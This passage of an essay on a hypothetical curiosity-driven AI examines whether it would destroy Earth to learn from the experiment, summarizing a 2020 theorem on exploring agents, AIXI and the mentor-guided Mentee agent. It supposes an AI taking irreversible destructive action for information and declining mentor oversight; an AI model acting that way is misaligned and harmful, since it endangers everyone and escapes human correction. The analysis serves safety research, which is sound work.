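Even if only destroying Earth could answer one of the machine's questions, the machine would have a reason to leave that experiment until last, because it could no longer observe the planet afterward. Unless it is impatient or the experiment has to happen soon, it gains by waiting. But once it has little more to learn from watching Earth, a destructive test may be the most informative thing left to do with the planet.

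### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a result that seems to make destruction inevitable. It concerns agents that learn by trial and error to collect rewards. At each step the agent acts, observes something and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every world that a computer program could generate, it eventually does as well as anyone could from its present position:

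$$V^{*}(h) - V^{\pi}(h) \to 0.$$

Here $h$ is everything that has happened so far, $V^{\pi}$ is the future reward the agent can expect, with later rewards discounted, and $V^{*}$ is the most that any agent could expect from the same point. A weaker version requires this only on average over time. An agent can fall into a trap and still satisfy both versions, because no agent could do better from inside the trap.

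The theorem also assumes that, in the real world, the agent can't reach a state in which it receives almost the maximum reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption *No Heaven*.

Under these conditions, for any event, with probability 1 either the event happens or the agent eventually stops getting recognizable opportunities with some fixed chance of bringing it about. The weaker kind of agent may still get such opportunities, but they become rare. Cohen and colleagues apply this result to the agent's own destruction and conclude that the agent ends up either destroyed or so limited that it couldn't destroy itself if it tried. The same reasoning applies to the destruction of Earth.

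Suppose the agent has pulled a lever a hundred times and decides never to pull it again. Some computable world matches everything the agent has seen but gives the maximum reward forever after the 101st pull. The agent has to do well in that world too, so it can't stop at a hundred. For the same reason, it can't stop at 101 or any later number. It could stop only if it were already getting nearly the maximum reward, which the No Heaven assumption rules out.

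The agent therefore keeps trying every course of action for as long as it has opportunities to do so. If each attempt has at least a one percent chance of destroying Earth, the planet has less than one chance in 20,000 of surviving a thousand attempts.

The paper recounts how one author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

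#### How far the theorem applies to Earth

The curiosity-maximizing machine doesn't need to be asymptotically optimal. Cohen and colleagues note that AIXI, an idealized agent that maximizes its expected reward given its beliefs, isn't guaranteed to be, and may stop exploring when the risk seems too great. In their simplified example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another either never gives a reward, or gives none until some unknown step and 1 from then on. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward is at most one in 103. Trying it again isn't worth giving up the 0.5, so the agent stops.

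A machine that maximizes information gain could stop for a similar reason. It would weigh what it might learn by destroying Earth against everything it could still learn from the planet, and it need not test a possibility it considers absurd.

The theorem is still relevant to curiosity, because two of the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, BayesExp and Inq, explore in bursts during which they act like Orseau's knowledge-seeking agent. Both end up destroyed or incapacitated. But they explore to collect rewards in any possible world, and guaranteeing this is what forces them to keep trying everything. The proof doesn't cover an agent that only seeks knowledge.

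Designers can also make exploration safer. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and rarely defers to the mentor. But Mentee is safe only if its mentor is, and a machine whose only goal was knowledge would have no reason of its own to accept the arrangement.

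The theorem also gives no date and doesn't require the agent to cause the event. In about seven and a half billion years, the Sun will probably swell and swallow Earth. If that happens, the conclusion holds for Earth's destruction even if the machine did nothing to cause it.
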